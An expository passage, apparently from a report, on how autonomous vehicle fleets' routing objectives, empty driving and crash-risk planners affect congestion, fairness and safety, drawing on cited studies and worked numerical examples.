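The selfish operator moves some vehicles off road A because they slow the rest of its fleet. This achieves three quarters of the possible saving in average travel time, and human drivers gain more than the fleet's passengers. The competitive operator does not make this change, because it would help human drivers more than its own passengers.

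The selfish fleet's good result depends on the human drivers staying on their current roads. Road A now takes 21.7 minutes and road B 24.2, so human drivers on road B have a reason to switch. If they all do, the operator's best response is to leave only a third of its vehicles on road A, and every trip takes 23.3 minutes again. In this example, central control of half the traffic closes most of the gap only until the human drivers switch roads.

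Jamróz and Kucharski also prove that a city can work out which roads a fleet's vehicles took if $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_H$, as it is for the selfish, competitive and malicious fleets. The city generally can't do this for a social fleet, because the operator sends its vehicles wherever human drivers leave room, so the total traffic on each road looks the same. This limitation matters less because the city has more reason to look for the harmful fleets. But the proof assumes that the city already knows the fleet's size and objective, and companies do not publish their objectives.

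### Vehicles that share an objective but not a controller

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested similar objectives in a simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. For 1,000 simulated days, 1,200 human drivers each chose among three routes. Autonomous vehicles then replaced 377 of them and learned for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers' habits stayed fixed. Both groups then adapted to each other for another 2,000 days.

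All the autonomous vehicles in a run had the same kind of reward, but no operator coordinated them, and each learned from its own trips. Some reward names also mean something different here than in Jamróz and Kucharski. The "altruistic" reward is everyone's average travel time, which they would call "social". The "social" reward weights that average and the vehicle's own time equally, and the "collaborative" reward averages the vehicle's own time with that of the other autonomous vehicles. The table shows how travel times changed after the autonomous vehicles arrived.

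| Reward | Autonomous | Human-driven | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four rewards all include the vehicle's own travel time, and their results are almost the same. As in Ingolstadt, the average improved while human drivers did slightly worse. With three runs each, the differences between the four are too small to show that counting other people's time had any effect.

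Rewarding vehicles for reducing everyone's travel time made those times longer, probably because one vehicle's route hardly changes an average over many vehicles, so the vehicle can't learn which route is better. A marginal-cost reward avoids this problem. A central operator would too, because it could compare whole assignments of vehicles to routes.

The malicious vehicles used the longest route between one pair of points more often. Traffic on that route has priority where it meets the others, so using it can make human drivers queue. A company would not accept trips 36% longer just to annoy other drivers, but it might accept longer trips if they brought in customers.

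### Routing to win customers

Jamróz and colleagues model a city in which every car can drive itself, and joining the fleet means flicking a switch. Driver $i$ joins, or stays, if

$$\gamma_i T_i\le t_{\min}$$

Here $T_i$ is the average travel time the operator offers that driver, and $t_{\min}$ is the expected time on the fastest road for someone who drives independently. The factor $\gamma_i$ is how long a minute in the autonomous vehicle feels compared with a minute at the wheel. It might be 0.7 for someone who works on the way and 1.3 for someone who dislikes being driven by software.

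If nobody has a factor above 1, the operator can keep every customer by copying the routes that people would have chosen themselves, which leaves traffic unchanged. Suppose instead that 10% of drivers have a factor of 1.3 and the rest have 0.7, and that two identical roads each take $10+10x$ minutes when a share $x$ of the traffic uses them. With an even split, every trip takes 15 minutes. This feels like 19.5 minutes to the drivers with a factor of 1.3, so they drive themselves. No fixed plan can attract them, because they can always take the faster road on their own.

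The operator can win over the reluctant customers by tossing a coin every morning to decide which road will be busy. It sends 90% of the traffic down that road, which then takes 19 minutes, and 10% down the other, which takes 11. The reluctant customers always get the clear road, and their 11 minutes feel like 14.3. Everyone else gets the busy road, and their 19 minutes feel like 13.3. Anyone who leaves the fleet has to guess which road is clear and can expect a 15-minute trip, so nobody leaves. The operator has the whole market, and the average trip rises from 15 minutes to 18.2.

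The customers who most like autonomous vehicles get the slowest trips because they are the least likely to leave. Uncertainty also makes independent drivers worse off than their 15-minute average suggests. If being a minute late is twice as bad as being a minute early, an independent driver should allow 19 minutes every day and will arrive eight minutes early on half of those days.

This result is a warning about an incentive more than a forecast. It requires an operator that knows how each customer feels about being driven, and independent drivers who have no live traffic map. The model also has no rival fleet that could offer the neglected 90% a better trip. Drivers in the model own their cars, whereas a robotaxi company would need about a fifth more vehicles to serve the same number of trips. A milder version seems more likely, in which a company gives the quicker route to customers who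 look ready to leave.

### The slow road at the optimum

Suppose instead that the operator runs every vehicle and wants only to minimise total travel time. On roads A and B above, it sends half the traffic down each. Road A takes 20 minutes and road B takes 25, so the average falls from 23.3 minutes to 22.5. Compared with the equilibrium, travellers on road A save 3.3 minutes each and those on road B lose 1.7, whereas in Pigou's example the optimum left nobody worse off.

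The operator could have people take turns. Everyone would then average 22.5 minutes over two days, which is better for all of them than the equilibrium. Jamróz and colleagues prove that such schedules also exist for more complicated cases, including ones where different customers get different averages. But on a slow day, a customer could save five minutes by driving down road A themselves. In their model, all customers would stay only if a minute in the autonomous vehicle felt no longer than eight ninths of a minute of driving.

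In *How Unfair is Optimal Routing?*, Roughgarden bounds how slow the slow road can be, measured as the longest trip time at the optimum divided by the trip time at the equilibrium. This ratio is at most 2 if travel time on each road is a linear function of its traffic, and at most $p+1$ if travel time is a polynomial of degree $p$ with no negative coefficients.

Roughgarden's example comes as close to 2 as one likes. Suppose the wide road in Pigou's example always takes 1.98 hours instead of one. At equilibrium, everyone still takes the narrow road and needs an hour. At the optimum, 1% of drivers, whom Roughgarden calls "martyrs", take the wide road, and their trip almost doubles. Everyone else saves 36 seconds, and the average trip gets shorter by only about a third of a second.

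The bound exists because, at the optimum, travel time plus the delay that one more car would add for others is the same on every route in use. An extra car adds no delay on a road that never gets congested, so that road can take as long as a busy road's travel time and added delay combined. With linear delays, the added delay is never more than the travel time, so the slow road takes at most twice as long as the busy one. With the fourth-power formula that traffic engineers use, it can take up to five times as long, but only when the busy road is far over capacity. If no road exceeds its capacity at the optimum, the limit is about 1.5 times.

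An operator can also choose a compromise between the equilibrium and the optimum. In *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, Jahn, Möhring and Schulz proposed minimising total travel time without sending anyone on too long a detour. On real road networks, this performed better than the equilibrium and was fairer than the pure optimum. In *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, Schulz (2006) later showed that this routing is both efficient and fair if the detour limit is based on travel times at equilibrium.

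*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) instead blends the two objectives by counting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the delay each driver adds for others. If delays are polynomials of degree $m$, setting $\alpha=(\beta-1)/m$ keeps the ratio between trip times to at most $\beta$. For fourth-power delays and a limit of 1.5, $\alpha$ is one eighth.

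These limits all protect the person with the longest trip. Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, argue that this lets a single outlier dominate the result, and propose dividing the average trip time by the fastest. They prove that this ratio has the same worst case as the older measures, but it can rank two networks in the opposite order. On roads A and B, the slowest trip takes 1.25 times as long as the fastest, and the average trip takes 1.125 times as long. In Roughgarden's example the figures are 2 and 1.01, so his network is less fair than roads A and B by the first measure but fairer by the second.

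### Delays in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco

Worst cases don't show how unequal delays would be in an actual city. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated fleets on the street networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, with trips drawn from taxi records. In the main tests, each city had as many vehicles as its map has nodes (roughly, junctions), which is about 4,600 in Manhattan, 10,100 in San Francisco and 18,700 in Chicago.

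The study compared several ways of coordinating the vehicles. The simplest sends each vehicle along its shortest path. PIBT settles conflicts between vehicles by priority, and GLC combines a similar local rule with shortest-path guidance across the city. FAIR-RD lets vehicles that are already late go first.

Hu and colleagues measured each trip's slowdown, which is its travel time divided by the time it would take on empty roads. To measure inequity by trip length, they sorted trips by length into ten equal groups and calculated the standard deviation of the groups' average slowdowns. To measure inequity by place, they subtracted the average slowdown for trips of similar length from each trip's slowdown, then calculated the standard deviation between taxi zones.

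Whether short or long trips were slowed more depended on the city and the method. In San Francisco, shortest-path routing slowed long trips most, while PIBT and GLC slowed short trips most. In Manhattan, GLC slowed longer trips more than the shortest ones. Hu and colleagues suggest two opposing causes. Long trips run into more queues, but the same wait is a larger proportion of a short trip. For example, a two-minute wait doubles a two-minute trip but adds a tenth to a 20-minute one.

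The pattern by place was more consistent. In all three cities, differences between zones grew with demand and were larger when Hu and colleagues grouped trips by origin than by destination. Zones with slow trips were next to each other, so whole districts got worse service than their trip lengths would explain.

The team also designed a rerouting method, SPARE. At regular intervals, it picks a limited number of vehicles with the longest accumulated waits and reroutes them around places where vehicles have recently been waiting. The table shows the results in Manhattan.

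| Method | Average slowdown | Gap by trip length | Gap by origin | Gap by destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 4.08 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.44 |
| FAIR-RD | 4.56 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| GLC | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| SPARE | 2.84 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

FAIR-RD, which lets late vehicles go first, did worse than GLC in every column. It changes which vehicles in a queue move first but leaves the queue in place. Changing the blend of equilibrium and optimum made little difference in Manhattan either. For every value of $\alpha$, the average slowdown stayed between 3.5 and 3.6 and the gap by origin between 0.94 and 1.00.

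SPARE works by spreading vehicles around the queues. In Manhattan, its fairness was mostly a by-product of less congestion. When Hu and colleagues had it choose at random among delayed vehicles instead of picking the most delayed, the results there hardly changed, and the gap between origins was slightly smaller.

The improvement was much smaller in Chicago and San Francisco. In Chicago, SPARE cut the average slowdown by 1% and the gap by origin by 8% compared with GLC. In San Francisco, it cut the slowdown by 2% and the gap by 3%. PIBT had a smaller gap by origin than SPARE in Chicago, but its trips were slower. Hu and colleagues tuned SPARE for each city, while the other methods kept their published settings.

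The simulation is a stress test in which every vehicle sets off at the same moment. Chicago's average slowdown of 17 would turn a ten-minute trip into nearly three hours. The simultaneous start may also exaggerate the gap between starting zones, because vehicles in a busy zone get in each other's way immediately. The taxi records contain no information about passengers' incomes or disabilities, so the audit can show that passengers in some districts wait longer, but not whether those districts are poorer.

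### Sharing turns at a junction

Fairness can also be part of the controller from the start. Shi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fair and Safe*, simulated a four-way junction where a central computer repeatedly picks one vehicle to follow its planned path while the rest work around it. Each vehicle $i$ has a priority score $p_i$, based on how long it has waited and on its recent turns. The computer picks the vehicle with the highest value of

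$$U_i=p_i-\frac{1.5}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(p_j-p_i,0)-\frac{0.5}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(p_i-p_j,0)+0.3\,v_i$$

where $N$ is the number of vehicles and $v_i$ is how far the vehicle's speed is from the average. The two sums come from a model of inequity aversion in behavioural economics, in which people dislike being behind others and, to a lesser degree, being ahead of them.

These sums only change how much the speed term matters. With these weights, the rest of $U_i$ always rises with $p_i$, so without the speed term the vehicle with the highest priority score would win whether or not the sums were included.

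The controller did perform well. With 3,600 vehicles an hour arriving evenly from all sides, it let 3,540 through, compared with 1,800 at an all-way stop, and the average delay was 2.2 seconds instead of 5.3. In a separate comparison with timed traffic signals, the average delay was 2.4 seconds instead of 5.5. Shi and colleagues measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when every vehicle has had the same number of turns $c_i$:

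$$J=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{N\sum_i c_i^2}$$

The index was 0.96 for the controller and 0.88 for the signals.

Drivers can get an equal number of turns and still wait for unequal times. Compared with the all-way stop, the controller cut the standard deviation of delays from 2.7 seconds to 1.3. But the average delay fell by a larger proportion, so waits became slightly less equal relative to the average. Most drivers would probably care more that the longest delay fell from 9.3 seconds to 3.6.

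The vehicles also passed closer together with the controller, though none collided. When traffic was heavy and came mostly from two sides, vehicles were less than two metres apart in 42 time steps, compared with 28 with signals. The smallest gap was 27 centimetres. The simulated cars could accelerate at 15 metres per second squared, far more than an ordinary car can, so real ones probably could not avoid crashing at such distances.

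### How fairness measures disagree

Suppose ten passengers each have a trip that would take 10 minutes on empty roads, and an operator can choose among three plans. In the first, five trips take 12 minutes and five take 18. In the second, nine take 14 minutes and one takes 24. In the third, all ten take 20. The last column averages the passengers' times after adding a penalty for inequity, using the junction controller's weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Lower is better in every column.

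| Plan | Average slowdown | Gini coefficient | Longest trip (min) | Time plus inequity penalty (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 12, five at 18 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 18 | 18.3 |
| Nine at 14, one at 24 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 24 | 17.0 |
| All at 20 | 2.0 | 0 | 20 | 20.0 |

The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between two trips, divided by the average trip, so it is 0 when all trips are equal. The third plan has the lowest coefficient, although every passenger but one would be better off under the second. The first plan is best if only the worst-off passenger counts. The second is best under the inequity penalty, because the penalty counts both the average and the differences. The first two plans have the same average slowdown.

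In the Manhattan audit, the fairer method also depended on the measure. GLC was marginally fairer than a version of shortest-path routing by the Gini coefficient (0.365 against 0.368), but less fair by the Theil index (0.227 against 0.217), which gives more weight to a few extreme delays. Both differences are small, but a company that could pick its measure after seeing the results could report either method as the fairer one.

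All these measures describe a single set of trips, which is a problem for a service that people use every day. If the second plan runs every morning, the scores are the same whether the 24-minute trip goes to a different passenger each day or always to the same one. Over ten days, taking turns would give everyone an average of 15 minutes, while without turns one passenger would spend 100 minutes more than each of the others. An auditor could detect the difference only by following passengers over time, which anonymous trip records do not allow.

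## Empty cars: avoiding parking fees and adding traffic

A driver who gets out downtown has to park the car, but an autonomous vehicle can drive off empty. Its software therefore has to choose where the car waits after each trip. If the reward function counts only the owner's costs, driving around in slow traffic may score better than paying to park.

### When driving costs less than parking

Suppose parking costs $p$ an hour and driving costs $c$ a mile. An hour of driving around at speed $s$ costs $cs$, so an empty car saves money by staying on the move whenever

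$$cs<p,\quad\text{or}\quad s<\frac{p}{c}$$

If parking costs 3 dollars an hour and driving costs 20 cents a mile, driving around is cheaper than parking at speeds below 15 miles per hour. Driving costs 2 dollars an hour at 10 miles per hour and 1 dollar an hour at 5 miles per hour. An empty car with no trip to make therefore saves money in the traffic jams it adds to, while cars with passengers lose time in them.

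Human drivers rarely circle to avoid parking fees because they would have to stay in the car. For someone who values their time at 15 dollars an hour, circling at 5 miles per hour costs 16 dollars an hour. If the car can circle empty, the cost falls to 1 dollar an hour.

*The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) works out the consequences for downtown San Francisco. Cars use more energy per mile in slow traffic, so $c$ is not constant, but the cost per hour still falls as cars slow down. For an electric car, it is 1.98 dollars at 14 km/h, 48 cents at 2 km/h and 29 cents at 0.5 km/h.

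An empty car can also avoid the fee by going home or by driving to a free street space, where the trip costs the same however long the car stays. A typical street with residents' parking is 5.6 kilometres from the city's Ferry Building, and the return trip costs 1.46 dollars. Cruising costs 48 cents an hour, so it is cheaper than that trip for stays of up to three hours.

The cars can create a jam without communicating. If each one turns into the slowest street at every junction, they gather on the same few streets and slow one another down. In the ring-road simulation by Chen and colleagues, selfish vehicles also bunched together, but this freed up road for the other vehicles.

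### Four thousand empty cars in San Francisco

Millard-Ball tested this turning rule in a traffic simulator, adding up to 7,500 empty cars to a map of downtown with no other traffic. The cars avoided streets at a complete standstill so that they could still get back to their passengers. With 4,000 cars, less than 15% of peak parking demand, their speed fell below 2 km/h. Cars that turned at random went about 5 km/h faster. The city measured an average speed of 14 km/h on downtown's main streets in the afternoon peak.

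Millard-Ball then assigned the cheapest option to each car in 86,453 trips to downtown on a typical weekday in 2015, assuming that cruising cars could slow to 2 km/h.

| Cheapest option | Share of trips | Cost per hour (cents) | Extra distance per trip (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park as before, free of charge | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to a free street space | 13% | 22 | 10.3 |
| Return home | 8% | 20 | 5.0 |
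| Cruise | 40% | 48 | 2.7 |

The average cost of parking fell from 4.66 dollars a trip to 48 cents. To estimate how many more people would then drive, Millard-Ball used a price elasticity of −0.3, a typical value for parking:

$$\frac{\text{trips after}}{\text{trips before}}=\left(\frac{0.48}{4.66}\right)^{-0.3}\approx1.98$$

Trips almost double, and the extra distance adds another 8%, so vehicle travel to and from downtown rises by 106%.

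The result depends heavily on the elasticity, because the calculation applies it to a 90% fall in price. Values from −0.20 to −0.38 give increases of 65% to 145%. The calculation also assumes that car parks don't cut their prices to compete, and it ignores road capacity, though some of the extra drivers would surely stay at home if traffic doubled. Millard-Ball presents the result as an illustration of scale, not a forecast.

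The extra travel hardly depends on cruising. If cars made no effort to find slow streets, only 6% of them would cruise, but most of the others would drive to free parking spaces, and travel would still rise by 112%. The jams would occur only if a designer wrote software to look for slow streets, or if a learning system learned to do so because its reward was based on the hourly cost of waiting.

### What robotaxis do between passengers

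The best records of real empty driving come from robotaxis. California's regulator requires operators to report how far their vehicles drive while waiting for a request, on the way to a pick-up, and with a passenger aboard. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 86 million miles. Passengers were aboard for about 54% of those miles. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025.

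*Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?* (Riggs, 2026) cites this improvement as evidence against forecasts that autonomous vehicles will add a lot of traffic. The trend reversed in the third quarter of 2026, when Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18%, its rides fell by 3%, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand or that cars may have been preparing for new service areas, but the data aren't enough to confirm either explanation.

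For ride-hailing with human drivers, *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) estimates that about a third of the distance in Toronto is driven empty. A study by Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, described in Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026), gives 0.49 empty miles per passenger mile for New York. The last column below gives the figures in empty miles per passenger mile.

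| Service | Share of distance without a passenger | Empty miles per passenger mile |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, California, 2023–2025 | 46% | 0.87 |
| Waymo, California, April–June 2026 | 41% | 0.70 |
| Waymo, California, July–September 2026 | 48% | 0.92 |
| Human drivers, Toronto, 2025 | about 33% | about 0.5 |
| Human drivers, New York | 33% | 0.49 |

On these numbers, robotaxis drive empty more than human drivers do. But Abdelhalim also cites an earlier estimate of over 40% for conventional ride-hailing. In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), a Waymo policy manager objects to comparing California with New York, because vehicles travel less far between passengers where demand is dense. A comparison within California would be fairer, but the filings for human drivers are too poor. According to *General Characteristics*, a page from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), Uber's reports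 put its mileage between 662 million and 1.6 billion.

Robotaxis don't appear to circle for hours to save on parking. The Hunter College study found that they spend about 58% of their empty time in California parked. Waymo says it prefers off-street lots, keeps to one waiting vehicle per side of a block, and avoids returning repeatedly to the same spot.

A fleet operator has good reasons to behave differently from a private owner. A commuter may need the cheapest way to keep a car waiting for eight hours, while Waymo's vehicles waited only about 18 minutes between trips at the end of 2025. Waymo also pays for the energy and wear of every empty mile, whereas ordinary ride-hailing platforms leave those costs to their drivers. If Waymo's empty vehicles caused a jam, its occupied ones would be delayed and earn less.

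The company doesn't pay for other people's delays, though. It profits from driving an empty car towards a likely customer if the quicker pick-up brings in more than the drive costs, however busy the street. Millard-Ball also expects that a fleet large enough for rush hour would have many idle cars at midday, and that an operator minimising its costs would send them to cruise or look for free street parking.

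In a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis in San Francisco, banning them from waiting at the kerb raised the fleet's total mileage by about 60% (Hubbard, 2026, *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*). Waymo had proposed the study, but Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, told Hubbard that the company supplied no data and that it was obvious beforehand that mileage would rise. The size of the increase is less certain, because the software simply gave idle vehicles short invented trips towards expected demand. San Francisco has no such ban (Streetsblog San Francisco, 2026, *Op-Ed*).

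Scarce parking could have a similar effect without a ban. The Hunter College study estimates that 2,000 robotaxis in New York would drive about 294,000 miles a day. If they parked for 25% of their empty time instead of 58%, they would drive about 62,000 more miles a day.

### More trips because trips are easier

Even with free parking everywhere, people might travel more if they didn't have to drive. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Harb, Xiao and colleagues (2018) gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a chauffeur for up to 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur stood in for self-driving software and could run errands without the participant in the car. Total mileage was 83% higher than in the weeks before and after, as Brenneis (2019) notes in *How might travelers behave with privately-owned AVs?*. The changes varied widely, and one person's mileage rose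 by 341%.

In a later, larger experiment in Sacramento, described in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) tracked every car in 43 households and found that mileage rose by 60%. Trips with only the chauffeur aboard made up just under half of the increase, and trips by friends and children another 6%. Most of the chauffeur's solo trips were to pick someone up or return home. Some people who had commuted by public transport now rode downtown in the car and sent it home to avoid scarce, expensive parking, which is one of the strategies in Millard-Ball's model.

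The participants were not typical. Of 862 households invited, 50 signed up, 88% of the adults who took part had a degree, and two thirds said they couldn't wait for autonomous vehicles. A third said they had moved activities into the chauffeur week. Leaving out trips beyond the Sacramento region cuts the increase to 44%. Other biases lower the increase. Participants paid their usual fuel and parking costs, and 70% said they would have used a real autonomous vehicle more, often because they felt awkward with a stranger in the car.

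Neither experiment could show what happens when everybody has such a car, because forty-three households are too few to slow down a city's traffic. If everyone drove 60% more, the roads would fill up and some of the new trips would no longer seem worth making.

Studies of whole populations predict much smaller increases. Lopez (2026), in *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*, reports a meta-analysis by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly with an average increase of 5.95% (5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for private ones). Riggs objects that most of the underlying studies are simulations that assume travel will feel cheaper, so they are bound to predict more of it. This criticism of the simulations is fair, but travel also increased in the chauffeur experiments, which measured actual behaviour. More travel therefore seems likely for privately owned cars, though an increase of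 anywhere from a few per cent to more than half is still plausible.

Some of the extra travel clearly benefited the people who did it. Retired people's mileage rose by 121%, and several described going out at night or to places they would never have driven to. One household included a person who could not drive because of a disability and had relied on public transport. The household's mileage rose by 700%, and that person's commute fell from an hour to half an hour.

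Participants made about 70% fewer trips by public transport. Only nine of the households had used it, so the exact figure is unreliable, but those trips were mostly commutes and long journeys, which a comfortable car can easily replace. Streetsblog California's *Study* (2026) raises the possibility of transit agencies going bankrupt. People without a car would suffer most from that, and from buses stuck in heavier traffic. The Sacramento experiment can't be used to estimate how much they would suffer, because it recruited only households that owned a car.

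### Safer per mile, but more miles

More travel also affects what a good safety record means. Geary and Danks, in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that we should care about the total number of deaths, not deaths per mile. If the rate per mile falls by a fraction $a$ and mileage grows by a fraction $b$, then

$$\text{new total}=(1-a)(1+b)\times\text{old total}$$

In their example, people drive 3 trillion miles a year with one death per 100 million miles, so 30,000 people die each year. Autonomous vehicles then reduce the death rate by 10%, to 0.9 per 100 million miles, but increase mileage by 20%, to 3.6 trillion miles. Annual deaths rise by 2,400 to 32,400, even though each mile is safer.

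The total falls only if $b$ is less than $a/(1-a)$. A 10% safer vehicle can offset about 11% more driving, and one that is twice as safe can offset a doubling. A 6% improvement would be enough to offset the 6% growth in the meta-analysis, but the rate would have to fall by 37.5% to offset the 60% growth in Sacramento.

The more miles robotaxis drive empty, the safer they must be per mile to carry people the same distance with no more harm. In late 2026, Waymo drove about 1.92 miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for human ride-hailing in New York. Its vehicles would therefore need to cause about 22% less harm per mile than those drivers, or 48% less than a private car that never runs empty. A much safer vehicle would meet both thresholds, but it would still take up as much road space when empty as when full.

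Geary and Danks suggest that regulators demand a safety record well above the human average, or license more vehicles only as safety improves. They also accept that a regulator might put mobility first, for example by approving vehicles early for people who can't drive. A regulator who counted only total harm would treat the Sacramento commuter's new freedom purely as added risk.

### Charging for empty cars

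The obvious remedies can backfire. The table shows the hourly costs in dollars, under four policies, for the earlier example of a car that costs 3 dollars an hour to park and 20 cents a mile to drive.

| Policy | Parked | Driving at 2 mph | Driving at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fee only | 3.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Double the parking fee | 6.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Parking fee, plus 1 dollar per empty mile | 3.00 | 2.40 | 12.00 |
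| 3 dollars per hour on the street, parked or moving | 3.00 | 3.40 | 5.00 |

Doubling the parking fee makes cruising more attractive. A charge per empty mile makes cruising more expensive than parking at 10 miles per hour but not at 2, so it rewards driving on the slowest streets. Only the charge for time makes parking cheaper than cruising at every speed. Millard-Ball therefore recommends two charges: one for time on a public street, whether parked or moving, and one for distance or energy to cover pollution and other harms. A surcharge on empty cars could be added.

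*Parking design and pricing for regular and autonomous vehicles* proposes parking prices that vary by time and place as a practical alternative to congestion charges. That could work in its model, where empty cars go to a parking space, but not for cars that can keep driving instead of parking. Cheap car parks on the edge of downtown would reduce cruising, but they would also attract more trips by making it cheaper to drive downtown.

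The same problem arises with the kerb space that robotaxi companies want. Waymo asks cities for permits that would formalise its cars' waiting at the kerb, and Streetsblog San Francisco replies that the company hasn't said whether it would pay. A kerb space at the right price could save several miles of empty driving, but providing it for free would also subsidise the ride.

A fee on empty miles is easier to apply to robotaxis than to private cars, because California already collects robotaxi mileage. But *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, warns that city staff elsewhere rarely have such data and have few tools to manage the companies. A charge per mile is also less likely to send robotaxis into traffic jams, because they wait only briefly and need to be near customers. However, the charge would fall most heavily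 on pick-ups in districts where few other passengers get out, so the operator might raise fares there or serve those districts less. Harb and colleagues recommend discouraging empty trips but making allowances for older, disabled and low-income people.

### A fault in the prices or in the reward?

An economist could object that the problem is the city's prices, not the vehicle. The vehicle minimises its owner's costs, and the city charges for parking on a street but not for driving slowly along it. Millard-Ball notes that human drivers do the same when they circle airport terminals to avoid paying for short-term parking. If the city charged for time on the road, or set a marginal-cost toll, the same reward function would lead the car to park, and engineers would not have to decide how to value delays to other road users.

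This objection seems right about the extra trips. A reward function can determine where a car waits, but it can't reasonably determine whether the owner's evening out is worth the traffic it causes.

The case for relying on congestion charges is less convincing for cars that seek out jams. Parking fees worked without road charges because drivers didn't want to spend their own time circling. Automation removes that deterrent as soon as the car goes on sale, while a congestion charge can take years to win political support, and New York is still the only American city that has one. In the meantime, a carmaker could program empty cars not to choose streets because they are slow. By Millard-Ball's figures, cruising at 14 km/h instead of 2 would cost the owner $1.50 an hour. A rival whose cars still sought out slow streets would have a small price advantage, so the rule would probably have to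 apply to every manufacturer.

Setting the road charge at the right level wouldn't be enough by itself either, because the charge affects only software that includes it in its costs. A planner that weighed parking fees against the cost of driving but left out the new charge would keep the car circling, and the owner would have to pay it.

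## Sharing out crash risk among passengers, pedestrians and cyclists

A count of total deaths doesn't show who dies. An autonomous vehicle influences who dies in ordinary driving, without breaking any rules, through small choices such as where it drives in its lane. When a car passes between a lorry and a cyclist, moving 30 centimetres away from the lorry brings it 30 centimetres closer to the cyclist.

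### Two positions in one lane

Engineers usually define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity:

$$R=p\times H$$

Here $H$ is the chance that the collision seriously injures that person. As an example with invented numbers, suppose autonomous vehicles, each with one passenger, pass between a lorry and a cyclist 100 million times. A collision with the lorry seriously injures the passenger in 30% of cases, a collision with the cyclist seriously injures the cyclist in 80%, and nobody else gets hurt.

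| In 100 million passes | Middle of the lane | 30 cm towards the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the lorry | 40 | 10 |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 10 | 20 |
| Passengers seriously injured | 12 | 3 |
| Cyclists seriously injured | 8 | 16 |
| Total seriously injured | 20 | 19 |

A planner that minimises the vehicle's own risk moves towards the cyclist, because this cuts the passenger's risk by three quarters. A planner that minimises total risk does the same, because this prevents one injury overall. A planner that minimises the greatest individual risk stays in the middle, where the highest risk to any one person is 12 in 100 million instead of 16.

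If moving over led to 30 collisions with the cyclist instead of 20, the total would be 27 and the second planner would stay in the middle too. It would also stay there if the car were empty, because only the cyclist's risk would count. The case for moving is stronger with two passengers, so a planner that minimises total risk can give a cyclist less room when the car carries more people.

In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue that such choices add up to a statistical trade-off between groups. Over 100 million passes, moving over spares nine passengers and injures eight more cyclists, even though no single pass involves a decision about who gets hurt. Their precedent is the bull bar, a rigid metal frame that protects the front of a car and makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. The harm was hard to see in any one crash but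 showed up in the statistics, and European regulators restricted the bars.

### A planner that counts everyone's risk

Carmakers have a commercial reason to protect passengers first. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) cites a study by Bonnefon's group, which found that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs. The planner presented in the 2022 paper is designed to share risk fairly instead.

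Like the planners described earlier, it compares many candidate trajectories, but for each one it also estimates the risk to every road user. A neural network predicts where the others will go, with a margin of uncertainty, and this gives the probability of a collision. The harm to person A in a collision with B depends mostly on how suddenly A's speed changes:

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}}$$

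$$H_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed of the two, and the constants come from American crash records, with separate values for people inside and outside vehicles. If an 1,800-kilogram car hits a cyclist and bicycle with a combined mass of 90 kilograms at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The formula ignores age, gender and other personal characteristics, as ethics committees have recommended.

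The planner first sets aside any trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. A car might therefore stay behind a cyclist instead of squeezing past. It then scores the remaining trajectories on comfort, progress and risk, with a risk cost of

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. $J_M$ is based on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ is a discount for responsibility, so the risk to someone who has broken a traffic rule counts for less.

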